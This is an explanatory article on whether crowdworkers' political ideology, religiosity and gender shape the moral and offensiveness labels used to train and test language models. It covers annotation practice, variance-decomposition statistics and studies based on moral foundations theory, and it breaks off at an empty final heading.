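# Annotators' politics, religiosity and gender as predictors of moral labels

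## What is a moral label, and why might it matter who gives it?

Language models learn about right and wrong partly from datasets of short texts judged by annotators, who are mostly paid workers on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Each judgement is a moral label, for example that an act is wrong, a remark is offensive or a sentence appeals to fairness. Developers also use the labels to test models, by counting how often a model's answers match the annotators'. Since at least 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have asked whether the labels depend on annotators' traits, including political ideology, religiosity and gender.

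In an invented item, a narrator writes, "My cousin got married in church. I'm not a believer, so I stayed in my seat while everyone else knelt to pray." Annotators must judge whether the narrator did something wrong. One says no, because nobody should have to fake a prayer, and another says yes, because a guest at a religious ceremony owes it some respect. Neither has misread the text or clicked carelessly. The dataset could record the majority answer, the split, or both answers with some facts about the two people who gave them. A model trained only on the majority answer gets no information about the disagreement.

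Real items divide people in the same way. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked volunteers from 87 countries to judge everyday situations and remarks. On average, men rated "telling a woman what to do" as okay and women rated it as bad. The researchers chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so it does not show how common such splits are.

### From several answers to one label

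Most moral datasets are made in a similar way. A research team posts a task on a platform and restricts who may take it, often by country and often with a test. For example, *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) collected moral rules of thumb about chatbot replies. It admitted only workers in the United States who got at least six of seven qualifying questions right, gave them feedback in a trial round, and ended up with 186 annotators. Workers then read instructions that define the label and give examples. Several workers, commonly three to five, label each item independently, and the team combines their answers, usually by taking the majority label. Some teams average the answers instead, or let an expert settle disputes.

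Some teams also discard items that people disagree on. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether a model can predict common moral judgements. For three of its five parts, five workers relabelled each crowdsourced example, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. For longer stories from Reddit, the team required 95% of readers' votes to fall on one side. It also steered writers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing. The wedding item would probably not have survived. This filtering is a sensible way to get a clean test, but it removes the items on which politics or religion could make a difference, so high agreement in ETHICS is weak evidence that annotators' values don't matter.

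Even without such filtering, a majority label doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Votes of three to two and five to nil produce the same label. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) checked how well majority labels represent individual annotators. In a dataset of emotions in text, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority on which texts express disgust, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.3 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Disgust in a text is not a moral label, and some of the 27 may have been careless. But once a team has discarded the individual labels, nobody can tell a careless annotator from one who consistently sees things differently.

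*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that a team must eliminate dissenting annotators or labels to get a high agreement score. That is too strong, since clearer instructions also raise agreement, but teams that want a high score do have an incentive to remove dissent.

A moral label also leaves out the annotator's reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 500 items adapted from ETHICS and explain their verdicts. The annotators agreed on 88% of final labels. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they also ticked the moral principles at stake, such as harm or honesty, and the average overlap between two annotators' choices was only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

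How much of this anyone can recover depends on what the team publishes. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail:

- the majority label alone
- the percentage of annotators who chose each label
- every annotator's own labels, under an anonymous identifier
- those individual labels plus information about the annotators, such as gender, age or survey answers

A disaggregated dataset keeps the individual labels. To test whether conservatives label differently from liberals, a researcher also needs to know each annotator's politics, which moral datasets rarely record. Ziems and colleagues asked their workers for their political leaning and gave them a short moral questionnaire, and they note that other popular moral datasets, including ETHICS, lack this information. This is probably one reason why there is much more evidence on offensiveness than on moral acceptability.

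### Four kinds of label

"Moral label" covers answers to quite different questions, and some of them invite a worker's own values far more than others.

The simplest kind of moral label is the annotator's own verdict on an action, such as whether it was wrong to stay seated. The everyday-morality part of ETHICS uses this kind of label, recording whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he or she did.

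A worker can instead estimate what other people think, such as what share of them would say that the guest behaved badly. For *Social Chemistry 101*, a collection of 292,000 everyday rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked workers what portion of people probably agree with each rule. Ziems and colleagues asked the same about people worldwide. In one part of ETHICS, workers ranked situations by pleasantness from the viewpoint of "a typical person from the US".

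Annotators' own verdicts can differ from their estimates of other people's. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), 612 annotators said whether they agreed with values, rights and duties that might bear on a situation. They agreed 81% of the time, less often than annotators had approved similar material in a quality check. The paper's explanation is that a person can find a value reasonable for someone to hold without holding it themselves.

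Labels of offensiveness or toxicity apply to remarks rather than acts. Suppose the wedding guest later posts "People who kneel in church are sheep," and annotators must rate how offensive it is. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked American workers how offensive and how racist they considered each post they read. The researchers did not define toxicity, because they wanted the workers' own opinions.

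Finally, a worker may label which moral foundation a text expresses. Moral foundations are a handful of basic moral concerns, such as care and fairness, from a theory in social psychology. A worker can recognise a concern without sharing it. An atheist can see that "a guest owes the ceremony respect" appeals to authority, or perhaps to purity. But workers can still disagree about which foundation a text expresses. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) discusses a tweet that calls for respect, integrity, humility and compassion in a leader, which two annotators labelled as care and one as fairness. Falk and Lapesa think that annotators fall back on their own morals to interpret such abstract language.

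Personal values can influence labels most when workers give their own moral verdicts or rate offensiveness, because no outside fact determines the right answer. An opinion poll could show that an estimate of public opinion is wrong, and a codebook can settle many disputes about which moral foundation a sentence expresses. But two workers who agree on every detail of the wedding can still disagree about whether the guest did wrong, because one holds prayer sacred and the other doesn't. Ratings of insults may also depend on whether the worker belongs to the group being insulted.

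The difference is one of degree, since Forbes and colleagues found that even estimates of public agreement varied slightly with workers' gender and the politics of their home state. A label's name can also mislead. For the "social judgment" label in Social Chemistry 101, workers were instructed to transcribe the judgment already contained in the rule, whether or not they shared it, although the name suggests their own verdict.

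### Ideology, religiosity and gender as survey answers

Researchers learn about annotators' traits by asking them, usually in a short questionnaire before or after the labelling, so how well each trait is measured depends on the question.

Political ideology here means a position between liberal and conservative, in the American sense of those words. Workers usually place themselves on a single scale from very liberal to very conservative. This is quick, but a moderate gets the same middle score as someone who is conservative about taxes and liberal about abortion. Some studies have only a proxy. Forbes and colleagues scored each worker by how their state had voted in the last four national elections, which is a very imprecise measure of an individual's beliefs. The scale also works poorly across countries. Sap and colleagues recruited only in the United States because political attitudes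 and perceptions of race differ so much around the world.

Religiosity is the strength of a person's religious commitment. A survey can ask workers how important religion is in their lives, how firmly they believe, or how often they pray or attend services. Religious affiliation is a different variable. Santy and colleagues recorded whether participants were Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish, Buddhist or spiritual. Someone who attends mass every morning and someone who almost never goes to church may both tick "Christian", so if commitment rather than affiliation affects moral labels, comparing Christians with everyone else will understate its effect.

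Gender is whatever the worker reports, usually man, woman, non-binary or another term. Nearly all the evidence compares women with men, because samples contain too few other people to analyse. Non-binary people made up 1% of the 641 participants in one of Sap and colleagues' studies. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had one non-binary annotator out of 1,481, whom they left out of the comparison between groups.

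All three traits are stand-ins to some extent. Nobody supposes that ticking "conservative" causes a worker to call something offensive. The thought is that conservatives hold certain values more often than liberals do, and that the values do the work. Moral foundations theory offers a way to measure those values directly. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other social psychologists developed it to describe how moral judgement varies between cultures and between political camps. They hold that people judge largely by intuition, and that the intuitions fall into a few kinds:

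- care, which responds to suffering
- fairness, which concerns justice, rights and cheating
- loyalty to one's family, group or nation
- authority, meaning deference to tradition and legitimate rank
- purity, also called sanctity, which reacts against what seems disgusting or degrading

The list of foundations varies somewhat. Ziems and colleagues used a version that adds liberty, and later work splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they have earned). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey based on the theory. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether somebody suffered, are when they decide whether something is wrong. They also rate how much they agree with a series of moral statements. Each person gets a score for each foundation. A revised version of the survey, the MFQ-2, scores equality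 and proportionality separately.

In this research, the moral foundations serve both as labels that annotators give to texts and as traits of the annotators. A single study can involve both.

### Whose view do the instructions ask for?

Instructions can affect how much workers' values influence their labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks workers for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply someone else's rules. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets are neither, because their creators never chose between the two.

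They ran an experiment to show the difference. Sixty workers in the United Kingdom, in three groups of ten men and ten women, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had split two to one on every post. One group answered a descriptive question ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"). Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the same question as the second group, with only a brief definition. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

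| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the increase in agreement came from the detailed guidelines. Workers who had only the brief definition agreed with each other no more than workers who gave their personal opinions, and Röttger and colleagues infer that they relied on their own opinions too. Many datasets give workers little more than a brief definition, so these datasets may be descriptive in effect, whatever their creators intended.

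Prescriptive annotation should therefore shrink the effect of identity. If a rulebook settles whether a post counts as hate speech, a liberal and a conservative who both follow it will give the same label, whatever their own views. A trait can also only account for disagreement that exists, and the guidelines in this experiment removed most of it. But the smaller effect of identity is an inference, because the experiment measured agreement and did not report whether the gap between men and women closed. A trait could still explain a large share of the little disagreement that remains. Rulebooks also have gaps, which workers fill with their own judgement, and where the rules do apply, the values of the people who wrote them replace those of the workers.

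For descriptive labels, where identity has the most scope, the questions are whether labels shift with an annotator's ideology, religiosity or gender, and how large any shift is compared with all the other reasons two people from the same country label the same text differently. A yes to the first question settles very little about the second. With enough annotators and labels, a study could show beyond reasonable doubt that religious workers judge the wedding guest a little more harshly on average, even though knowing a worker's religiosity would barely help anyone guess their answer.

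## How is an annotator's influence on labels measured?

Suppose several hundred workers rate, from 1 to 5, how wrong it was for the wedding guest to stay seated, and then rate a few dozen other acts. To find out how much of the variation in their ratings goes with a trait such as religiosity, researchers usually treat every rating as a sum:

label = overall mean + item effect + annotator effect + residual

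The item effect is the difference between an item's typical label and the overall mean. Theft, for example, has a higher item effect than skipping a prayer because it is typically rated as more wrong. The annotator effect is a worker's stable tendency to rate everything higher or lower than other workers do. The residual is the difference between the actual rating and the model's prediction, which is the sum of the overall mean and the two effects. If the overall mean is 2.5, the item effect for staying seated is −0.4, and a strict worker's annotator effect is +0.6, her predicted rating is 2.7. If she answers 4, the residual is 1.3.

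An annotator may have rated an item about prayer 4 because prayer matters to her more than most things do, in which case she would probably give it a 4 again next month. This is annotator-by-item interaction. Or she may have been tired, or torn between 3 and 4, which is noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate components of a label, but researchers can only tell them apart if the same annotator judges the same item more than once, and few datasets include this.

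In an example from *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, a study of how people rate images, one person gives three images 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 5, 6 and 7. The second person's ratings are all four points higher, which is purely an annotator effect. If the second person had answered 3, 2 and 1 instead, the two would have had the same average, and their disagreement would have been entirely interaction (or noise).

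Even when annotators differ only in their average rating, the reason is ambiguous. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a participant's high average may come from a generally favourable view or from a habit of using the top of the scale. Likewise, an annotator who gives high wrongness ratings could have strict morals or the same habit.

Estimating an annotator's influence requires overlapping ratings. If each worker rated a single item that nobody else rated, a harsh worker and a bad act would look the same. In annotation data, each worker rates many items and several workers rate each item, which statisticians call a cross-classified structure. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 workers in the United States rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments for part of a dataset called POPQUORN.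 Each worker rated about 50 comments, and each comment received 8.7 labels on average.

No worker saw every comment, so the data are only partially crossed, and an apparent difference between groups of annotators may come from which comments each group happened to see. In a hate speech dataset, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to posts full of slang and misspellings. The paper traced this to chance, because such posts had happened to go to more Hindu annotators.

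### Variance components and R²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The model treats item effects, annotator effects and residuals as unrelated to each other, so their variances add up to the total variance of the labels. Each is a variance component. Dividing one by the total gives an intraclass correlation (ICC):

annotator ICC = annotator variance / (item variance + annotator variance + residual variance)

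An annotator ICC of 0.15 means that stable differences between annotators account for 15% of the variance in labels. It is also the expected correlation between two labels that one annotator gives to two randomly chosen items.

A study with enough data can split the residual further. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance, annotator-by-item interaction for 22.9%, the items for 7.3% and remaining noise for 32.6%. Emoji ratings aren't moral labels, and three people are far too few to generalize about annotators. But the interaction was almost as large as the annotator effect, and a model with a single residual would have combined it with the noise.

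So far nothing in the model refers to politics, religion or gender. These enter as fixed effects, meaning measured predictors whose coefficients the model estimates. Annotator and item effects are random effects: the model gives each worker and each item its own baseline, or random intercept, and estimates how widely the baselines spread. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define two summaries of such a model. With traits as the only fixed effects, they are:

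marginal R² = trait variance / total variance

conditional R² = (trait variance + item variance + annotator variance) / total variance

Trait variance is the variance of the model's predictions from the traits alone, and annotator variance is the variance between annotators that the traits don't explain. Adding a useful trait mostly moves variance from the annotator component to the trait component. A trait that shifts all of an annotator's labels equally therefore can't explain more variance than the annotator component had in the model without traits. If that was 15% of the total, a marginal R² of 3% is a fifth of the possible maximum.

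Conditional R² depends on which random effects the researcher included. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) reports marginal and conditional R² for ten datasets, using a random intercept for the text but none for the annotator. The difference between the two figures is therefore the share of variance explained by the texts. The residual contains everything that neither texts nor traits explain, including stable differences between annotators, so it is not all noise.

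The usual model for yes-or-no labels predicts the log-odds of a yes, and on that scale the residual variance comes from a convention instead of the data. One convention sets it at π²/3, or about 3.29. An alternative that Nakagawa and colleagues describe always gives at least 4. The same labels can therefore yield two values of R², and neither is directly comparable with an R² from a five-point scale.

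Traits also overlap. Religious Americans are more often conservative, so religiosity and ideology explain some of the same variance in labels. Suppose each explains 3% of the variance alone and the two together explain 4%. Then each adds only 1 percentage point to what the other explains, and they share the remaining 2. The amount a predictor adds is its part R². *partR2*, a paper about software for this calculation, points out that predictors often explain a large share alone and very little once correlated predictors are in the model. So religiosity can have a low part R² and still have a real connection to labels.

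Published values of marginal R² rarely come with a margin of error. In *A Geometric Perspective for Marginal R2*, Qin, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) note that existing measures have no unified procedure for calculating standard errors and confidence intervals, and they propose one. Until researchers adopt a procedure like this, the difference between reported values of 2% and 4% deserves little weight.

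### Correlations, standardised coefficients and group gaps

Many studies of annotators give no variance components at all. They report a correlation, a standardised coefficient or a gap between groups.

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for. A standardised β is a regression coefficient measured in standard deviations (the square root of the variance). A β of 0.2 for conservatism means that a worker one standard deviation more conservative gives labels 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the other predictors held fixed. β equals r when there is only one predictor, but not when there are several correlated predictors, and its square is then no longer a share of variance.

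Cohen's d suits comparisons between two groups, such as women and men. It is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to r is:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The formula follows from the definition of variance. If the standard deviation within each group is 1 and the means are d apart, each group's mean lies d/2 from the overall mean. The gap then contributes d²/4 to a total variance of 1 + d²/4. Its share of the variance is therefore d²/(d² + 4), and r is the square root of that share. A d of 0.32 gives an r of 0.16, which means the gap accounts for about 2.5% of the variance.

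The share of variance explained (R²) shrinks when the groups are unequal in size, so a small minority can differ a good deal from everyone else and still have little effect on it. If only one worker in ten belonged to the smaller group, the same d of 0.32 would account for about 0.9% of the variance.

### One trait, two percentages

The size of an r or a d also depends on whether researchers relate the trait to individual labels or to the average of each worker's labels. Using averages gives much larger values.

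Take an invented dataset in which item variance is 0.40, annotator variance 0.15 and residual variance 0.45, so that the total is 1. Every worker rates the same five items, and the researcher computes each worker's mean. Because the items are the same for everybody, they contribute nothing to the differences between these means. The annotator variance remains in full, while averaging over five labels divides the residual variance by five:

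variance of workers' means = 0.15 + 0.45/5 = 0.24

Suppose that religiosity correlates 0.37 with workers' mean labels. It then explains 0.37², or about 14%, of the variance between those means. That variance is only 24% of all label variance, so religiosity explains 0.37² × 0.24, or about 3.3%, of the total.

Both figures are correct. The 14% is relevant to what distinguishes harsh workers from lenient ones, and the 3.3% to predicting a particular worker's label for a particular text. Religiosity is almost useless for that prediction, since knowing it reduces the typical error by less than 2%.

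The larger figure also depends on how many items each worker rates. If religiosity shifts all labels equally, the same workers and the same trait would give these results:

| Shared items per worker | Variance of workers' means | Trait's share of that variance | Trait's share of all label variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 14% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 21% | 3.3% |

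Even if the workers were the same, a study with 50 items per worker would appear to find an effect four times as large as a study with one item per worker. Two published percentages may therefore not be comparable if they are percentages of different quantities.

### Treating one worker's labels as independent

A worker who labels 50 comments supplies 50 labels but only one data point on religiosity, politics or gender. An analysis that treats the labels as 50 independent observations will greatly understate the uncertainty in the trait's estimated effect.

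How overconfident the naive analysis is depends on how similar each worker's labels are. In the invented dataset, after accounting for item differences, the correlation between two labels by the same worker is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25. For a worker-level trait, the true sampling variance of the estimated effect is then larger than the naive analysis suggests by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.25, or about 13. The standard error, the square root of the sampling variance, should be 3.6 times as large. With the standard error understated by that much, a trait that had no effect would pass the usual 5% significance test in almost 60% of studies.

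Pei and Jurgens modeled the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN with a random intercept for each comment but none for each worker, and reported significant effects of several traits. Maurer and colleagues refitted the model with and without an intercept for each worker. Adding it raised the standard error for the difference between women and men from 0.020 to 0.072, again a factor of 3.6, and no trait effect remained significant.

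The estimates hardly moved. Black workers rated comments 0.18 points higher than Asian workers in one version and 0.19 points higher in the other, but the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.24. The reanalysis therefore shows that 262 workers were too few to establish a racial difference in offensiveness ratings, not that there is none. It also means that this error distorts significance tests more than R². When Hu and Collier added an annotator effect to their own models, the trait coefficients stayed very similar.

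The problem is probably common. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression analyses of annotator traits, including POPQUORN's, and none of them had an annotator intercept.

### Too many traits for the number of workers

Each added trait raises R² a little even if it is unrelated to the labels, because it will match some of their variation by chance. Suppose a researcher records 20 irrelevant facts about 60 workers, such as whether they own a cat. On average, these facts will account by chance for 20/59, or 34%, of the variance between the workers' means. If the workers all rate the same 50 items in the invented dataset, this is 5.4% of all label variance, more than religiosity actually explained.

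A combination of enough traits identifies a single annotator. A pool of 60 annotators may contain only one retired Catholic nurse with a graduate degree. If a model uses all four traits, its coefficients describe how she labels and provide no evidence about other nurses or other Catholics.

Schreck and Wiesenfarth (2022), in *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model*, discuss the standard correction for ordinary regression, in which n is the number of observations and k the number of predictors:

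adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

The correction extends to models with random effects by subtracting the part of the explained variance that comes from uncertainty in the coefficients. For traits, the relevant n is the number of workers. Applying the correction to the 60 workers' means reduces the variance explained by irrelevant facts to zero on average. Using the 3,000 labels as n reduces it only from 5.4% to 4.8%.

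A more direct check is to fit the model on some workers and see how well it predicts the labels of others. Maurer and colleagues did something similar with a toxicity dataset of 4,309 annotators from many countries. They split the annotators into two equal groups with similar traits, fitted the same model to each, and kept only effects that were clearly different from zero. About half of these effects appeared in both groups. Their method pushes weak effects towards zero, so a less cautious analysis would probably have replicated worse.

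### Looking only for average shifts

A model with a single coefficient for religiosity estimates whether religious workers give higher or lower labels on average. Suppose they judge the seated wedding guest more harshly than other workers, and judge someone who mocks atheists more leniently. If half the items are of each kind, the two tendencies cancel. The coefficient and marginal R² are then both zero, and the researcher wrongly concludes that religiosity doesn't matter.

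An effect that cancels out across items can be large. If one standard deviation of religiosity raises labels by 0.3 on half the items and lowers them by 0.3 on the rest, it accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of a total variance of 1, or 9%. That is nearly three times the share in the worked example, and all of it is counted in the residual as annotator-by-item interaction.

Researchers can test whether a trait's effect depends on the item by adding an interaction term to the model, for example between religiosity and whether the text mentions worship. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found no trait with a clear average effect on offensiveness ratings, but hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

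If nobody knows which feature matters, the model can let the trait's effect vary from item to item, which is called a random slope. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* (Johnson, 2014) shows how to calculate R² in that case. The variance of the slopes counts as random-effect variance, so it raises conditional R² and leaves marginal R² near zero. Even a correctly fitted model can therefore have a low marginal R² when the trait influences labels, so readers also need to look at the slope variance.

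A drawback of testing for interactions is that a few traits combined with a few dozen text features produce hundreds of coefficients. Maurer and colleagues' model for POPQUORN had 455 effects for 262 annotators. A researcher who predicts which items a trait should affect, and in which direction, needs far fewer coefficients.

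## Do liberal and conservative annotators label differently?

Moral psychology offers such predictions for political ideology. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. They hypothesize that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly.

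In the first of four studies, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations, such as a denial of someone's rights, were to their moral thinking. In the second, participants judged moral statements and scenarios. In the third, they said how much money they would want to do things that violate a foundation. The fourth compared how often sermons in liberal and conservative churches used words related to each foundation. The same pattern appeared in all four studies.

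Only the second study resembles annotation. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that relevance ratings reflect people's theories about their own judgement, not necessarily how they judge. A worker could sincerely say that purity means nothing to her and still be revolted by a post about a desecrated grave. Some of the scores were also noisy. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions captures one thing and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.39 for the three authority questions.

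### How far apart are liberals and conservatives?

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples with 33,804 participants, added 192,870 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on YourMorals.org, and again found the basic difference between liberals and conservatives. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, did the same with 96,851 people from other countries and found correlations of similar size. In the table, a positive number means that conservatives, or people on the right, endorse the foundation more. The last column shows roughly where 95% of the true correlations should lie, calculated from the variance between samples that Castilla-Estévez reports.

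| Foundation | Average correlation with conservatism | Likely range across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.61 |

The largest average, for authority, explains only 15% of the variance in people's scores. The ranges are wide partly because "liberal" and "left" mean different things in different countries. This difference matters less for a dataset whose workers are all American.

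But the link also varies within the United States. Kivikangas and colleagues found correlations close to zero among Black respondents in representative samples, according to *Liberals vs Conservatives*, online teaching notes that quote their paper. Young (2021), in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, reports that conservative women in the meta-analysis endorsed care about as much as liberal women did, so the gap on care came from men. Young also reports that effects were about twice as large in the YourMorals data as in the other samples, probably because people who seek out a morality survey tend to be more interested in the topic and hold stronger views. Crowdworkers take part for the money, so the smaller estimates are a better guide to them.

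According to Castilla-Estévez's summary of the earlier meta-analysis, the binding foundations correlated more strongly with social conservatism than with economic conservatism. An annotator who wants low taxes but has no interest in tradition may therefore label more like a liberal than her position on a single liberal-conservative scale suggests.

### Do the foundations really explain the difference?

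Some psychologists accept that liberals and conservatives disagree but doubt that they have different moral foundations. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that everyone judges acts by the harm they see in them, so a conservative condemns disloyalty because he expects it to hurt people. *Liberals vs Conservatives* replies that this works only if harm is defined very broadly, to include damage to loyalty, purity and social order. The dispute matters less for labels, because a conservative worker who thinks that swearing coarsens children will give a sweary post a higher rating whether her concern counts as purity or harm.

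In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) had 100 experts assess how 40 influential people had affected each moral foundation. They then asked 177 liberal and conservative American professors to judge these people, and concluded that both groups relied on common foundations. Professors are an unusual sample, and judging a famous person's whole life is unlike judging a single post. Still, annotators also judge concrete cases, so liberal and conservative annotators may differ less in their labels than in their questionnaire answers.

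The binding foundations may also partly measure right-wing authoritarianism, a trait that combines submission to authorities with hostility towards people who break conventions. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reports that authority scores correlated 0.50 with conservatism and 0.66 with right-wing authoritarianism. For purity, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.69. To address this, the paper measures the foundations through choices that set one against another. Conservatism still went with less concern for care (−0.24) and fairness (−0.47) and more for authority (0.39) and loyalty (0.22). So the pattern doesn't depend on one questionnaire, although making people trade foundations off will sharpen contrasts between them.

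### What should happen to labels?

If the theory is roughly right, which group gives higher offensiveness ratings should depend on the text. Liberals should rate posts that demean a minority higher, because such posts violate care and fairness. Swearing, blasphemy and contempt for parents or the flag should get higher ratings from conservatives, who should also judge the wedding guest who stayed seated during the prayer more harshly. Either group could give the higher rating to his later remark that people who kneel in church are sheep, since it insults a group of people and mocks something sacred.

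The theory also implies that the differences will mostly be small. Suppose that endorsement of authority correlates 0.3 with how wrong people think it was to stay seated, and that ideology affects the ratings only through authority. Ideology would then correlate 0.39 × 0.3, or about 0.12, with the ratings and explain 1.4% of their variance. A larger correlation would suggest that ideology also affects the ratings in other ways.

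### Fifteen posts and 641 workers

Sap and colleagues provide the most detailed test, though for offensiveness and racism ratings rather than for judgements of right and wrong. They ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 641 workers all rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind:

- anti-Black posts without swearing, such as one asking why there is no white history month
- posts with swearwords but no insult to any group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites
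- posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, with no swearing and no racist content

Because Mechanical Turk workers are mostly white and lean liberal, the team used a short survey to find enough Black and conservative participants. Of the final participants, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Some recruitment notices mentioned free speech or hate speech, which may have attracted people with strong opinions on those subjects. As with YourMorals, this could make the correlations larger than they would be among ordinary workers.

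Workers rated how racist they thought each post was. For offensiveness, they rated both how offensive the post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Half of the offensiveness score is therefore an estimate of other people's reactions. This may be one reason politics had a weaker link with offensiveness ratings than with racism ratings for the anti-Black posts (−0.37 against −0.44).

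After rating the posts, workers answered questions on seven attitudes:

- racist beliefs, from an established survey called the Modern Racism Scale, with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights"
- belief that hate speech harms minorities
- support for people's freedom to say offensive things
- traditionalism, meaning the importance of obedience, self-restraint, respect for elders and custom
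- language purism, or the belief that there is such a thing as proper English
- empathy
- altruism, which the researchers measured by the importance of equality and social justice

For each kind of post, Sap and colleagues correlated these scores with each worker's average rating. A dash marks a correlation that was not significant.

| Annotator's score | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive | AAE posts rated racist |
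|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.53 | – | – |
| Freedom of offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | 0.25 | – |
| Language purism | −0.17 | 0.11 | – |

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive than liberals did, but they rated the swearing as more offensive. Which group is more easily offended therefore depends on the kind of post. A study of only one kind could wrongly suggest a general difference, and in a dataset that mixes both, the opposite differences could cancel out. Other traits may also change the effect of politics, as age does in some ratings of hate speech.

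The correlation of −0.44 is large for this field. It means that politics explains 19% of the variance in workers' averages over five posts, but politics would explain a much smaller share of the variance in single ratings. Differences between the posts were larger than any political difference. The anti-Black posts scored between 2.4 and 3.6 standard deviations higher than the other two kinds.

### Why do racist beliefs predict labels better than politics?

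Workers' racist beliefs correlated −0.57 with their racism ratings of anti-Black posts, while their conservatism correlated −0.44. The two scores correlated 0.70 with each other. One can estimate from these figures that, among workers with the same score for racist beliefs, conservatism would correlate only about −0.06 with the ratings. Among workers with the same politics, racist beliefs would still correlate about −0.41 with the ratings. So conservatives and liberals who reject the statements on the racism scale probably label anti-Black posts similarly.

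Something similar holds for swearing, but the attitude that matters there is traditionalism. Conservatism correlated 0.17 with the offensiveness ratings, and this would drop to about 0.05 among equally traditional workers. Political ideology seems to predict labels because it is a proxy for more specific attitudes, and which attitude matters depends on the post.

This helps explain the size of the effect on anti-Black posts. Conservatism's average correlations with care and fairness are −0.15 and −0.24, together too weak to account for the −0.44 effect, even allowing for noise in the questionnaire. Attitudes to race explain the remainder much better than a general concern for care or fairness does.

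However, these correlations are not clear evidence that racist beliefs are the cause. The scale contains the statement that minorities "have gotten more economically than they deserve", and one of the five posts reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Anyone who agrees with that statement is unlikely to find the post racist. The survey and the labelling task measure nearly the same thing, so they would be expected to correlate strongly, and this limits what the correlation explains. Another statement on the scale, that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States, is partly a factual claim, and a worker could agree with it out of either ignorance or resentment. The correlations also don't show whether people's politics shape their views on race or the other way round.

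### A more realistic dataset

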